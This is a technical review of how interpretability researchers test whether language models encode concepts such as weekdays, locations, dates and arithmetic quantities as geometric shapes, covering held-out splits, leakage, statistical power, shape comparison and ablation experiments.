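|---|---|---|
| New prompts for known values | The probe memorised its prompts, or the centroids are noisy | Any arrangement of distinct centroids |
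| One value of the concept | The rule fitted to the other values does not extend to this one | Any sequence in which neighbours are similar |
| A group of values, or a region | The probe could only fill small gaps | A cue that varies across groups in the same way as the target |
| A whole condition, such as a context or type of text | The probe's direction is specific to the conditions it was fitted on | A cue that all the conditions share |

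### New prompts for known values

A researcher might fit the weekday circle on 15 of the 20 sentence templates and score it on the other five. New prompts land near their own day's centroid, which the probe already maps to the correct position on the circle, so the score measures how widely the prompts scatter and how precisely the training prompts determine each centroid. With the scatter of 0.65 circle-radii that Gupta and colleagues found on web text, the average of 20 activations would still differ from the true centroid by about 0.15 radii if their deviations were independent. More prompts would shrink that error.

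This score does not depend on the arrangement of the seven days. On a regular simplex, the probe does equally well with the days in any of the 360 orders.

Large datasets can have the same limitation. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits smooth functions of the release date to Llama 2 7B's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. It uses half the works for training and half for testing. The training half averages about 210 works per year, so the test set contains new titles from periods already covered in training.

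### Leaving out one value

In this example, m centroids lie at the corners of a regular simplex, with corner i at eᵢ, at distance 1 along axis i. The targets z₁, …, zₘ are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. We leave out corner m and fit a general linear probe with an intercept to the rest. Of the many exact fits, standard software again returns the one with the smallest weight norm. Its weight vectors are linear combinations of the training corners' offsets from their mean c, because any other component would increase the norm without improving the fit.

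The missing corner's offset from c is perpendicular to every training offset:

(eₘ − c)·(eᵢ − c) = 0 − 0 − 1/(m − 1) + 1/(m − 1) = 0.

The probe therefore gives the missing corner the same output as c, which is the mean of the training targets. All m targets add up to zero, so the other m − 1 add up to −zₘ, and the prediction is

−zₘ/(m − 1).

The missing value lands near the centre, slightly on the wrong side. Its error is m/(m − 1) times the radius, and leaving out each value in turn gives R² = 1 − (m/(m − 1))². For ten digits this is 1 − (10/9)² = −0.23, although all ten training fits were perfect. A ridge penalty does not change the prediction. (This R² uses the circle's centre as its baseline. Measured against the mean of the training targets, it would be exactly 0.)

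Suppose each digit's centroid is the sum of a point on a real circle in one plane and a corner of a simplex in other dimensions. The probe with the smallest weights then behaves like a ridge regression on the circle, with a penalty that grows with the size of the simplex.

| Share of variance from the circle | Predicted position of the missing digit, as a multiple of the true one | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|
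| 0% | −0.11 | −0.23 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 1.00 |

If the digits form a circle in the main directions of the activations, the probe predicts the held-out digit well. If the circle is faint, the probe can fit the training digits with smaller weights by using directions specific to each digit, which don't help it predict a new one. A low score is therefore strong evidence against a dominant circle but weak evidence against a faint one.

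A high score rules out the simplex, but a random walk can also produce one. If the steps of the walk are perpendicular and equally long, the squared size of the weights is proportional to the sum of the squared jumps between successive outputs. The smallest weights that fit the other digits therefore place a held-out digit halfway between its two neighbours. For ten digits and one full turn, this midpoint is in the right direction from the centre, at 81% of the radius. The first and last digits have only one neighbour, so they are placed at the same point as that neighbour. The overall R² is 0.89, even though the data contain no circle.

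One check on the number helix is limited because the numbers Kantamneni and Tegmark left out (3, 13, 23 and so on) all had close neighbours on both sides. Smoothness alone could have been enough to place them roughly correctly.

Leaving out a longer stretch of values distinguishes a real circle from a random walk. For example, if 100 values make one full turn, a researcher can omit a consecutive third of them. On a random walk, the probe places the missing values along a straight chord, whose midpoint is only about half a radius from the centre. On a real circle, the remaining values determine the plane, and the probe places the missing ones on the arc.

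### Maps and timelines in language models

The best-known use of such splits is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), a study of the Llama-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark collected six datasets, including the names of 39,585 places around the world and 28,389 New York Times headlines. They ran each name or headline through the models, took the activation on its last token, and fitted a ridge regression to predict the latitude and longitude or the date. On held-out world places, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91. Small neural networks used as probes did little better than the linear ones.

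They also raised an objection to their own result. The model might have a nearly perpendicular direction for each country and represent nothing else about location. A probe could then assign each country's direction the coordinates of that country's centre. This would produce a good map of the world, but the layout would come from the probe's training labels, because the model would represent only which country a place is in.

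To test this, they left out one country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year at a time. For each item, they measured the proximity error, the share of other items whose predicted positions are closer to the item's true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Names | Group left out | R², ordinary split | Proximity error, ordinary split | Proximity error, group left out |
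|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for world places more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put a held-out country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model represents location and that the probe memorises the conversion to latitude and longitude. They noted that a hierarchy of features for membership in regions, some larger than countries, could produce the same result.

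Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. If the other items are spread evenly along a line and the probe places them correctly, always predicting the midpoint gives an error of 0.375. The world and US errors are well below that, but the New York error is not. The small increase in error for centuries and decades is weaker evidence than it looks, because a missing century lies between two that the probe has seen.

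*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis for world places and historical figures with Llama-2-7B and an older model, Pythia-2.8B. On the original split, Llama-2-7B again reached an R² of 0.88 for latitude and longitude. But when Barenholtz widened the gap by leaving out each of five continents in turn, predictions of the missing coordinates from both models, and from word embeddings such as GloVe, were worse than always guessing their mean, with R² between −0.94 and −0.22.

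For historical figures, Barenholtz divided the years of death into five blocks with equal numbers of people and left out one at a time. R² fell from 0.78 to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.70 to 0.11 for Pythia. Word embeddings scored below zero. The language models' timelines therefore generalize a little to periods left out of the fit, but most of their accuracy depends on including people from the same era in the fit.

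The ordinary split could not reveal this, because nearly all the variation in location is between countries. Predicting the mean coordinates of each place's country gives an R² of at least 0.96, higher than the language model's. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predictions and the true coordinates was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe.

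Llama-2-7B also represents some information about where a place lies within its country. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear function of country could predict, then fitted probes to the remainder. Their overall R² was at most 0.01, but their correlations within countries were 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had largely missed this information and mainly captured the much larger differences between countries.

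A model may still have a map even if the probe fails on whole continents. Karkada and colleagues report that language models represent maps as curved sheets, and that higher-frequency waves in the same vectors ("overtones") make the coordinates easy for a linear probe to recover. A probe fitted to four continents may combine these waves in a way that flattens the sheet there but not over the fifth. The failure does refute the stronger claim that latitude and longitude lie along two fixed directions for the whole world.

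New names can also share clues with the training names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the coordinates using only the sequences of two to four characters in each name. The R² was 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for US places, and the language model's probes still score a good deal higher. For New York City, spelling alone reached 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The published probes had scored 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest, so they are no evidence that the models have a map of the city beyond the borough names and street numbers in the text.

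### Leaving out whole conditions

A probe can do well on new values and still depend on the conditions it was fitted in. Researchers test for this by fitting the probe in some conditions and scoring it in another. Kutluozen and colleagues, for example, fitted a position probe on one image style and scored it on another.

Probes for truth show why this is useful. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported a direction in language models that separates true statements from false ones. Garg trained a classifier on only the wording of statements from two sets of number comparisons. It reached 97 to 99% accuracy on new statements from the same set, but only 49%, which is chance, on Spanish–English translations. The published probes reached 97% on the same transfer, so the wording of the number comparisons cannot explain their accuracy on the translations.

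Neuroscientists have turned the idea into a measure called cross-condition generalisation performance. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies it to a game with four invented words, such as "baf" and "teq". The player answers "left" or "right" to each word and receives $25 or $5 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The game has two hidden contexts, and switching between them reverses the correct answer to every word. A player who has understood this can change all four answers after a single mistake.

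The four words and two contexts give eight conditions, one for each word in each context. To test whether context has a general representation, Zeng and Wang trained a linear classifier on three conditions from each context and tested it on the remaining two. There are four ways to choose the held-out condition in each context, so they averaged the accuracy over all 16 splits.

If the eight conditions form a regular simplex, a classifier trained on all of them separates any four from the other four perfectly on new trials of those conditions. But a condition left out of training is equally far from all the training conditions, so its prediction falls halfway between the two classes and accuracy is 50%. If the conditions instead form a box, with context along one edge, accuracy on the left-out conditions is 100%.

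A second measure, the parallelism score, compares directions without a classifier. Zeng and Wang paired each of the four condition means in one context with a mean in the other, took the vector between each pair, and averaged the cosines of the angles between these four vectors. There are 24 ways to pair the means, and the score is the highest average among them. The score is 1 if the means form a box, because the vectors are parallel, and 0 if they form a regular simplex, because the vectors are perpendicular.

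Zeng and Wang used two nulls to test different claims. For ordinary decoding accuracy, they shuffled the labels and refitted the classifier. Beating this null shows only that activations differ between the contexts, as they also would in a simplex. For the two geometric measures, they shuffled the activation coordinates, using a different random order for each condition. This preserves all distances between trials within a condition but breaks any direction that the conditions share. They also repeated the search over the 24 pairings in this null, because the search would otherwise inflate the parallelism score relative to the null.

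Beating the second null shows that the conditions are aligned in some way, but not that they form a box. Similarity among just a few conditions could also be enough to beat it, since the reordering destroys every similarity between conditions at once.

Zeng and Wang tested eleven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared sessions in which the model's accuracy was above chance right after its first mistake ("with inference") with sessions in which it was not. In the analysis below, they fitted the context classifier to two words and tested it on the other two. They fitted the word-identity classifier in one context and tested it in the other.

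| Measure | Context, without inference | Context, with inference | Word identity, without inference | Word identity, with inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new trials | 0.788 | 0.862 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Accuracy across conditions | 0.754 | 0.850 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 | 0.954 | 0.966 |

The representation of context transfers well between words, and better in sessions with inference. Model size may explain part of that difference, because larger models showed inference more often and also tended to have stronger context geometry. Zeng and Wang shuffled the session labels across all models, so their test does not separate the effect of model size from a difference tied to inference itself. Shuffling the labels within each model would separate them.

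In activations recorded before the word appeared, accuracy across conditions was about 0.90. This figure is less informative because the game picks the next word at random. The four conditions within a context can therefore hardly differ at that point, and leaving one out amounts to testing on new trials. As expected, the ordinary accuracy was also about 0.90.

### Leakage

A held-out score is reliable only if nothing from the test data has influenced the fit. The most common leak is using test scores to make a choice, such as which layer to report. Suppose a researcher fits useless probes at 32 layers and scores them on 100 sentences, 50 from each of two classes. A standard score is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. A useless probe's AUC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.058. If the 32 scores were independent,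 the best of them would average about 0.62.

If a researcher uses test scores to choose the period of a helix, a pair of principal components or the strength of a ridge penalty, information from the test set leaks into the fit. Even fitting PCA to all the data leaks a little, because the components adapt to the test points.

Near-duplicates are harder to notice. If one paraphrase of a sentence is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the sentence. Researchers avoid this by putting all versions of a sentence, or all prompts from a template, on the same side of the split. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, compared these grouped splits with random ones for probes that detect gender, race, religion and age. Random splits raised the AUC by at most 0.011. The gap was small because their templates appeared equally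 in every class, and they recommend measuring this gap in other datasets to check for leakage.

The word game has two possible leaks of this kind. First, when a condition had fewer than 15 trials, Zeng and Wang sampled with replacement, so copies of one trial could fall on both sides of the split for ordinary accuracy. Leaving out whole conditions prevents this. Second, the model reads the entire history of the game, so successive trials share almost all of their text. Each context lasts for a block of 15 to 32 trials, and a classifier could learn to recognise individual blocks and the context each belonged to. Leaving out conditions doesn't prevent this, because trials from the missing conditions come from the same blocks. Comparing the results with either null wouldn't reveal it, because both nulls would destroy this cue along with the real structure. Leaving out whole blocks as well would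 prevent the second leak.

The general remedy for leaks through choices is a nested split. For ten digits and a helix of unknown period, it works as follows.

1. Set one digit aside.
2. Choose the layer, the number of principal components and the period by leaving out each of the other nine digits in turn.
3. Refit the helix to all nine digits with those choices and predict the missing one.
4. Repeat for every digit and compute a single R² from the ten predictions.

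The choices may differ from digit to digit, so the final score measures the whole procedure, including the search. Barenholtz used a simpler version, choosing layers on a validation set taken from the training data and fixing one layer in advance for the tests on whole continents and periods. A nested split does not remove near-duplicates, so these must stay on the same side of the split at both levels.

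### Too few data to find a real shape

Strict tests increase the opposite risk, that a real structure goes undetected. Hai and Li worked out when this happens for probes that detect which demographic group a text refers to. They distinguish marked sentences, which mention the group, from neutral ones, which do not. In their model, the activations for the two groups form two clouds whose centres are s standard deviations apart, and neutral sentences lie midway between them. If a share α of the sentences is marked, the highest AUC that any classifier can reach is

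α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences are marked, one is, or neither is. With neither marked, the classifier can only guess.

The held-out tests applied the formula to six language models and four attributes. When every sentence was marked, all 24 combinations had an AUC of 1.000, although s ranged from about 8 to 40. With 300 sentences and 30% marked, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73, close to the predicted ceiling of 0.755. Both tests used the same models, so the lower AUC is due to the sentences rather than a weaker representation.

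The number of sentences a test needs depends on how this ceiling compares with chance variation. With n test sentences split equally between the groups, the AUC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). A test at the 5% significance level will detect a real effect 80% of the time if the true AUC exceeds 0.5 by about 2.5 of these standard deviations. For clearly separated groups, this takes 32 sentences if 30% are marked, but about 870 if only 5% are. An auditor with 100 sentences, 5% of them marked, will therefore usually find nothing, and Hai and Li argue that the auditor should then report "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

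These numbers are optimistic because they are calculated as if the researcher already knew the best direction. In simulations with known s, trained probes needed a marked share 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum. More flexible probes did not help. On the language models, linear probes detected the groups in 69 of 72 settings, small neural networks in 53, and kernel classifiers in 46.

Repeating cross-validation with different random splits to gain power can inflate the false positive rate. On pure noise, Hai and Li found that treating five repetitions on the same sentences as independent evidence gave false positives in 22 to 37% of tests at a nominal 5% level. Averaging the repetitions and widening the standard deviation by a factor of 1.4 lowered the rate to between 1.7 and 4.1%.

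The formula also assumes that neutral sentences contain no information about the group, which is not quite true. Probes trained only on marked sentences partly separated neutral sentences about male-dominated occupations from those about female-dominated ones (AUC 0.69 to 0.87). Counting explicit mentions would therefore understate the signal in ordinary text, where occupation and gender are related.

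For shapes, power depends mainly on the number of values. Suppose a circle always accounts for 10% of the variance among the centroids, a regular simplex accounts for the rest, and there are enough prompts to remove all noise. Leaving out one value at a time then gives an R² of 0.09 for seven weekdays, 0.36 for ten digits, 0.47 for twelve months and 0.98 for 100 numbers. Extra prompts would not raise the score for the weekdays.

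## Comparing candidate shapes and testing whether the model uses them

A curve can fit the data better than it fits data from any null model and still have the wrong shape. Suppose the centroids of 100 successive years are evenly spaced along a half circle. The table shows what share of their variance each of four curves explains, and what share each would explain on average for 100 independent random vectors.

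| Curve | Years on a half circle | Independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 83% | 1% |
| Circle with one full turn | 76% | 2% |
| Half circle | 100% | 2% |
| Cubic polynomial | 99.9% | 3% |

The full circle scores 38 times its chance level, although the years never return to their starting point. The cubic polynomial has an almost perfect score and contains no circle. To choose between such candidates, researchers have to score them against one another on the same data.

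### Figures that do not split into simpler features

Engels and colleagues first asked whether a figure in a plane is a single two-dimensional feature or two one-dimensional features plotted together, a more basic question than which curve fits best. They call a cloud of points reducible if some rotation makes it separable or a mixture. In a separable cloud, the two coordinates are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. In a mixture, the two features are never active together, as when each breed of dog has its own axis.

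Real clouds meet these definitions only approximately, so two indices measure how close each cloud comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations of the cloud. Mutual information is how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to a single straight line. An irreducible figure has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

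The researchers grouped the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and computed both indices for each group. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, which they had already picked out by eye, scored among the highest on both.

Neither index uses the names of the days, so a ring in alphabetical order scores the same as a ring in calendar order. Points can also score high without forming a ring. The smallest mutual information is 1.95 bits for seven tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon and 2.52 bits for seven at random places in the plane, so the random clusters look even less separable. In both cases, a straight line passes through at most two of the seven clusters. High scores are therefore evidence against two independent or alternating features, but they do not show that the shape is a circle.

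### Scoring rivals by distance

Supervised multidimensional scaling compares named shapes directly. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, describe each shape by the distances it implies between labels. For dates scaled to run from 0 to 1, with a gap of δ between two dates, four of their seven candidates are:

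- a line, with distance δ;
- a half circle, with distance 2 sin(πδ/2);
- a circle, with distance 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ));
- separate clusters, with distance 0 for equal labels and 1 for all others.

1 January and 31 December are at opposite ends of the line and the half circle, but next to each other on the circle.

For each candidate, the method fits a matrix W that projects the activations so that their squared distances match the implied squared distances as closely as possible. It then computes the stress on activations that it did not use in the fit:

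S = Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are two activations, dᵢⱼ is the distance the shape implies, and the sums run over all pairs. A perfect match gives 0, and a matrix that sends every activation to the same point gives 1.

Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts about three people, each with a date, time or duration, and asked the model which person met some condition. The table shows the best shape for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in each task. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

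| What the question is about | Best shape | Stress | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of dates | Circle | 0.082 | 0.81 |
| Season of a date | Clusters | 0.0009 | 0.74 |
| Temperature at that date | Clusters | 0.0015 | 0.51 |
| Year of a historical event | Half circle | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Length of an activity | Logarithmic line | 0.044 | 0.30 |
| Frequency of an activity | Logarithmic line | 0.024 | 0.46 |
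| Time of day | Circle | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Phase of the day | Clusters | 0.0008 | 0.66 |

The first three tasks use the same sentences and differ only in the question. At the last token of the prompt, the best shape was a circle when the question was about order and a set of clusters when it was about the season. A single fixed arrangement of dates would not predict this change.

The stress scores separate some candidate shapes much better than others, and they barely separate a line from a half circle. A line fits points lying exactly on a half circle with a stress of 0.015 or lower, and a half circle fits points lying exactly on a line with a stress of about 0.010. For historical events, the best-fitting shape has a stress of 0.11, so every candidate has at least that much misfit, which is far more than the difference between a line and a half circle.

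Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that scores are often close. To choose between close scores, they resampled the data 500 times and tested whether one shape consistently ranked first. But all 500 resamples come from the same data, so even a tiny difference will be significant in a test that counts them as separate observations, if there are enough resamples. Repeated cross-validation inflated false positives in a similar way in Hai and Li's study.

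In the three-dimensional projection, at most four points can be equally far from one another, so clusters can fit four seasons perfectly but not twelve months, whatever the activations look like. The researchers report similar results with more dimensions. The matrix W can also stretch and shear the activations, so low stress shows only that a linear map can recover the shape from the activations, which may not have that shape themselves. Fits to random labels had high stress, which rules out simple memorisation but not the possibility that the stretching produced the shape.

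### Averaging the fit over a prior

Adding features to a curve never worsens its best fit, so a fair comparison must penalize them. Bayesian evidence does this by averaging the probability of the data over every size and orientation a shape could have, weighted by a prior chosen before the fit. A flexible shape could have produced many different datasets, so it gives each a lower probability.

The simplest case is a single extra feature with weight w. Suppose the data put w at ŵ with standard error s, and the prior for w is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance α. The log evidence for including the feature, minus the log evidence for leaving it out, is

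½(ŵ²/s²)·α/(α + s²) − ½ ln(1 + α/s²).

The first term increases as the fit improves, and the second is a penalty for flexibility. A lead of 5 nats means the data are about 150 times as probable with the feature as without it. The table gives the lead, in nats, for s = 0.1.

| Estimated weight | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.7 | −1.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

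At a threshold of 5 nats, a weight four standard errors from zero passes under two of the priors but fails under the widest one. A narrower prior makes a small weight easier to accept because it assigns less probability to large weights that never occur.

### Shapes in arithmetic

Kumar and colleagues used this kind of comparison on two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B. They recorded activations at the equals sign, in five layers, for problems the model answered correctly. Their 108 concepts included the operands, their digits, the carries and the answer. They also repeated the analysis after removing the direction of the answer token, and again after scaling every activation to unit length. Every case then went through four stages:

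1. They found the orthonormal directions in which the centroids differ by more than shuffled labels allow (at least one in 89% of the 1,620 unaltered cases).
2. Within those directions, they compared the evidence for six named shapes with the evidence for a cubic polynomial. A shape had to beat the cubic by 5 nats, or by 10 if the concept had six values or fewer.
3. They removed the directions of related concepts, which they had listed in advance, and computed the lead over the cubic again.
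4. They altered the activations in the directions the shape occupies and measured the effect on the answer.

To earn the strictest grade in the second stage, a shape also had to win under three different prior variances and predict held-out problems nearly as well as the best alternative. In 338 cases, the winner met these conditions and also clearly led the runner-up, and all of these winners were ribbons or tori.

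A ribbon suits a two-digit number, which increases steadily while its last digit cycles. A torus, which combines two periods such as 10 and 5, suits a single digit. But given the number of features, there may be a less interesting explanation. The table covers all 1,457 cases in which the researchers fitted shapes.

| Shape | Features | Cases with the highest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0 |
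| Circle | 2 | 4 |
| Helix | 3 | 2 |
| Circle with a drifting radius | 3 | 0 |
| Cubic polynomial | 3 | 13 |
| Torus | 4 | 230 |
| Ribbon | 5 | 1,208 |

The two most flexible shapes scored highest in nearly every comparison, probably because the penalty for flexibility was too small. If the prior variance equals the noise variance, the penalty for an extra feature is about ½ ln n nats per coordinate, or 4.5 nats for the 8,415 additions that GPT-J solved. The median number of coordinates was nine, so the penalty for two extra features would be about 80 nats. Among the six main concepts of each task, the median lead over the cubic in strongly supported comparisons was 10,866 nats. With so many problems, extra features improve the score whenever they fit any consistent detail of the centroids, even if all the candidate shapes are only approximations.

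The baseline matters for the same reason. A cubic polynomial explains 81% of the variance of a random walk through 100 values, a helix explains 82%, and a ribbon, which contains the helix, explains more. With thousands of problems per case, this small advantage over the cubic could exceed 5 nats, so a random walk might be classified as a ribbon. A degree-five polynomial, which has as many features as the ribbon, would be a stricter baseline.

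The winners had to stay ahead at prior variances of 0.1, 1 and 10, so the results depend less on the prior's overall width. Kumar and colleagues gave the ribbon's two most distinctive features a prior variance ten times smaller than the rest. They describe this as lowering the prior weight of those features, but as the single-weight table shows, it can also make small weights easier to accept. They took the candidate periods from a frequency analysis of the same centroids. The evidence averages over those candidates, but not over the periods already excluded by that analysis.

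### Owned and inherited shapes

A probe for one concept can pick up the geometry of another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21. A ring of answer digits could therefore come entirely from how the model represents that partial product. Kumar and colleagues call a shape "inherited" if it comes from a related concept and "owned" if it belongs to the concept under test.

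They compare the shape's lead over the cubic before and after projecting out the related concepts. They count the shape as owned if the lead grows and as inherited if it shrinks or stays the same. Of 1,330 shapes, 253 (19%) were owned and 1,077 (81%) inherited.

Under this rule, a shape can count as inherited even when most of the evidence for it survives the removal. For example, a ribbon that leads by 10,000 nats before the removal and by 9,000 afterwards counts as inherited. If the removed directions all lie within the probe's subspace, the change in the lead depends only on whether the removed part fits the ribbon or the cubic better. The remaining part, which might belong to the concept itself, then has no effect on the classification.

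The lists of related concepts also determine much of the outcome, as a breakdown by type of concept suggests.

| Type of concept | Passed all four stages | Owned, out of all shapes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum, minimum and differences of the operands | 10 | 108 of 252 |
| Sum of the operands | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| Running sums | 7 | 49 of 180 |
| Operands | 17 | 25 of 124 |
| Column sums | 7 | 30 of 151 |
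| Digits of the operands | 2 | 33 of 298 |
| Partial products | 3 | 5 of 98 |
| Carries | 0 | 0 of 88 |
| Digits of the answer | 0 | 0 of 129 |

The maximum, minimum and differences supplied 43% of all owned shapes, and their lists of related concepts contained only the two operands. A related concept missing from a list could make an inherited shape look owned. The last digit of a product had seven related concepts on its list. One of them, the partial product, completely determines that digit, so removing it should remove everything that separates the digits. Kumar and colleagues expected this result, and it occurred in all 30 cases. Some of the 81% therefore follows from arithmetic and would be the same for any model that represents the partial product.

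The clearest case of a quantity with its own shape is the sum of the two tens digits at layer 20 of GPT-J. Removing both digits took away 70% of the variance, but the ribbon's advantage in fit over the cubic grew from 29,580 to 55,758 nats. The model therefore seems to represent the sum in a way that the two digits do not explain.

The overall proportion was stable in checks that kept the rule and the lists fixed. It hardly changed between the three preparations of the activations, and requiring a margin of 5 nats would have changed only four verdicts. Resampling the concepts gave a range of 13 to 25% owned.

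The 46 cases that passed all four stages cover 26 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, because the same combination could pass under more than one preparation. Of the 1,330 shapes, 32% met the strictest shape grade, 19% were owned and 42% affected the answer. If these three properties were unrelated, about 33 shapes would have all three. The actual number, 46, is only moderately higher, so a shape that passes one test is not much more likely to pass the others.

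### Removing or replacing the shape

To find out whether a model uses a shape, researchers have to change the activations. In ablation, they replace the part of an activation inside a subspace with its average or with zero. In patching, they replace it with the corresponding part from another input. If the output changes more than when they do the same to other subspaces of the same dimension, the model depends on something in the chosen subspace.

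Finding a shape in a model's representations does not show that the model uses it. GPT-2 has a clear weekday circle, but Engels and colleagues found that it correctly answered 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", when guessing would give 7. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29.

For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle. They then changed the activation's position on that circle to that of a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this moved the answer almost as far towards the new day as replacing the whole activation did. The circle therefore carries enough information to produce the answer, but it is not the only source, because the effect was weaker when the rest of the activation kept its original values.

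With five components and seven days, the map has a chance level of 5/6, so it would have produced a good circle for almost any order of the days. Repeating the intervention with the days scrambled around the circle would show how much of the effect depends on their calendar order. Engels and colleagues also placed the activation at many other points inside and outside Mistral's circle and found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. This fits a circular code, but it would also happen if a later layer compared the activation with seven fixed directions and picked the closest match.

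The model's representation of the answer gives further evidence for a circular code. From Mistral's layer 25 activations, the researchers subtracted everything that the starting day and the number of days explained separately. The answers formed a clean circle in the two main components of the remainder, though the analysis hadn't fitted them to one. In another test, the representations of "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" moved towards the neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues, working with Llama 3.1 8B, found no such meaning in the points between weekdays.

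In arithmetic, Kumar and colleagues ablated at most five directions that the fitted shape occupied. Accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, which is 61% of the 12.6-point drop from ablating the probe's whole subspace. Inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as owned ones (42% and 41%), so the model can depend on a shape whichever concept it belongs to.

Their random subspaces are a weak control. Five random directions out of 4,096 hold about 0.1% of the variance, so ablating them hardly changes the activation. The 61% is also not evidence that the curve matters, because five directions are already more than half of the median probe subspace. Five random directions from inside that subspace would be a better control. Tiblias and colleagues found that noise in a two-dimensional subspace for dates lowered accuracy, while noise in fewer than 100 random dimensions had no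 detectable effect. This result has the same problem, because a model that stored dates in any other arrangement within those two dimensions would react in the same way.

Lower stress also went with higher accuracy in three Llama models (rank correlation 0.51). However, the tasks with only a few categories had the lowest stress and a higher average accuracy (0.68, against 0.43 for the rest), so the correlation may reflect the kind of question rather than the quality of the shape.

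Gurnee and colleagues used a more specific test for the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ablated the subspace of the average activations for each count, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break, whereas general damage would have affected other tokens too. They then took a prompt whose current line was 42 characters long and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another. Doing this within six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

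These interventions show that the model uses the count stored in the subspace. The evidence for the curve itself comes from the weights of several attention heads, the components that compare one token with others. These weights apply a rotation that lines up the curve with the one for line width. The heads use different offsets, and together they estimate how many characters remain. An arbitrary arrangement of 150 points would not line up under a rotation in this way.

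The ripples in the curve need no explanation specific to counting. When Gurnee and colleagues took points on a ring, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressed them into five dimensions, the ring developed the same kind of ripples.

### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the path between two values as well as the values themselves. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and joined the averages with a smooth curve. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. Then they moved the activation from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the model's outputs strayed from the output curve.

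| Task | Distance from normal outputs, along the curve | Same, in a straight line | Agreement of reverse-engineered path with the curve (R²) | Same, for a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Moving along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal on average. The last two columns come from the opposite experiment, in which the researchers chose a sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line did.

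This is good evidence against straight-line steering between distant values, but weaker evidence for the curve's exact shape. The curve passes through the average activation of every value in between, and at each average the model naturally gives that value as its answer. A curve drawn through the weekdays in alphabetical order would therefore produce answers in alphabetical order. A closer comparison would be straight segments that join the averages in calendar order. If they worked as well as the smooth curve, the bend between neighbouring days would not improve steering.

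The reverse search has a similar limitation, because a path that has to produce Tuesday and then Wednesday must pass through regions that yield those answers. The R² also does not measure deviation in directions the fitted curve does not use.

Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances along the two curves and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.999. Much of this agreement would arise without any shared geometry. Suppose two unrelated random walks have steps of equal length, and we label the points along each in alphabetical order. The distance along either path is the number of steps between two points times the step length, so the two sets of distances correlate perfectly.

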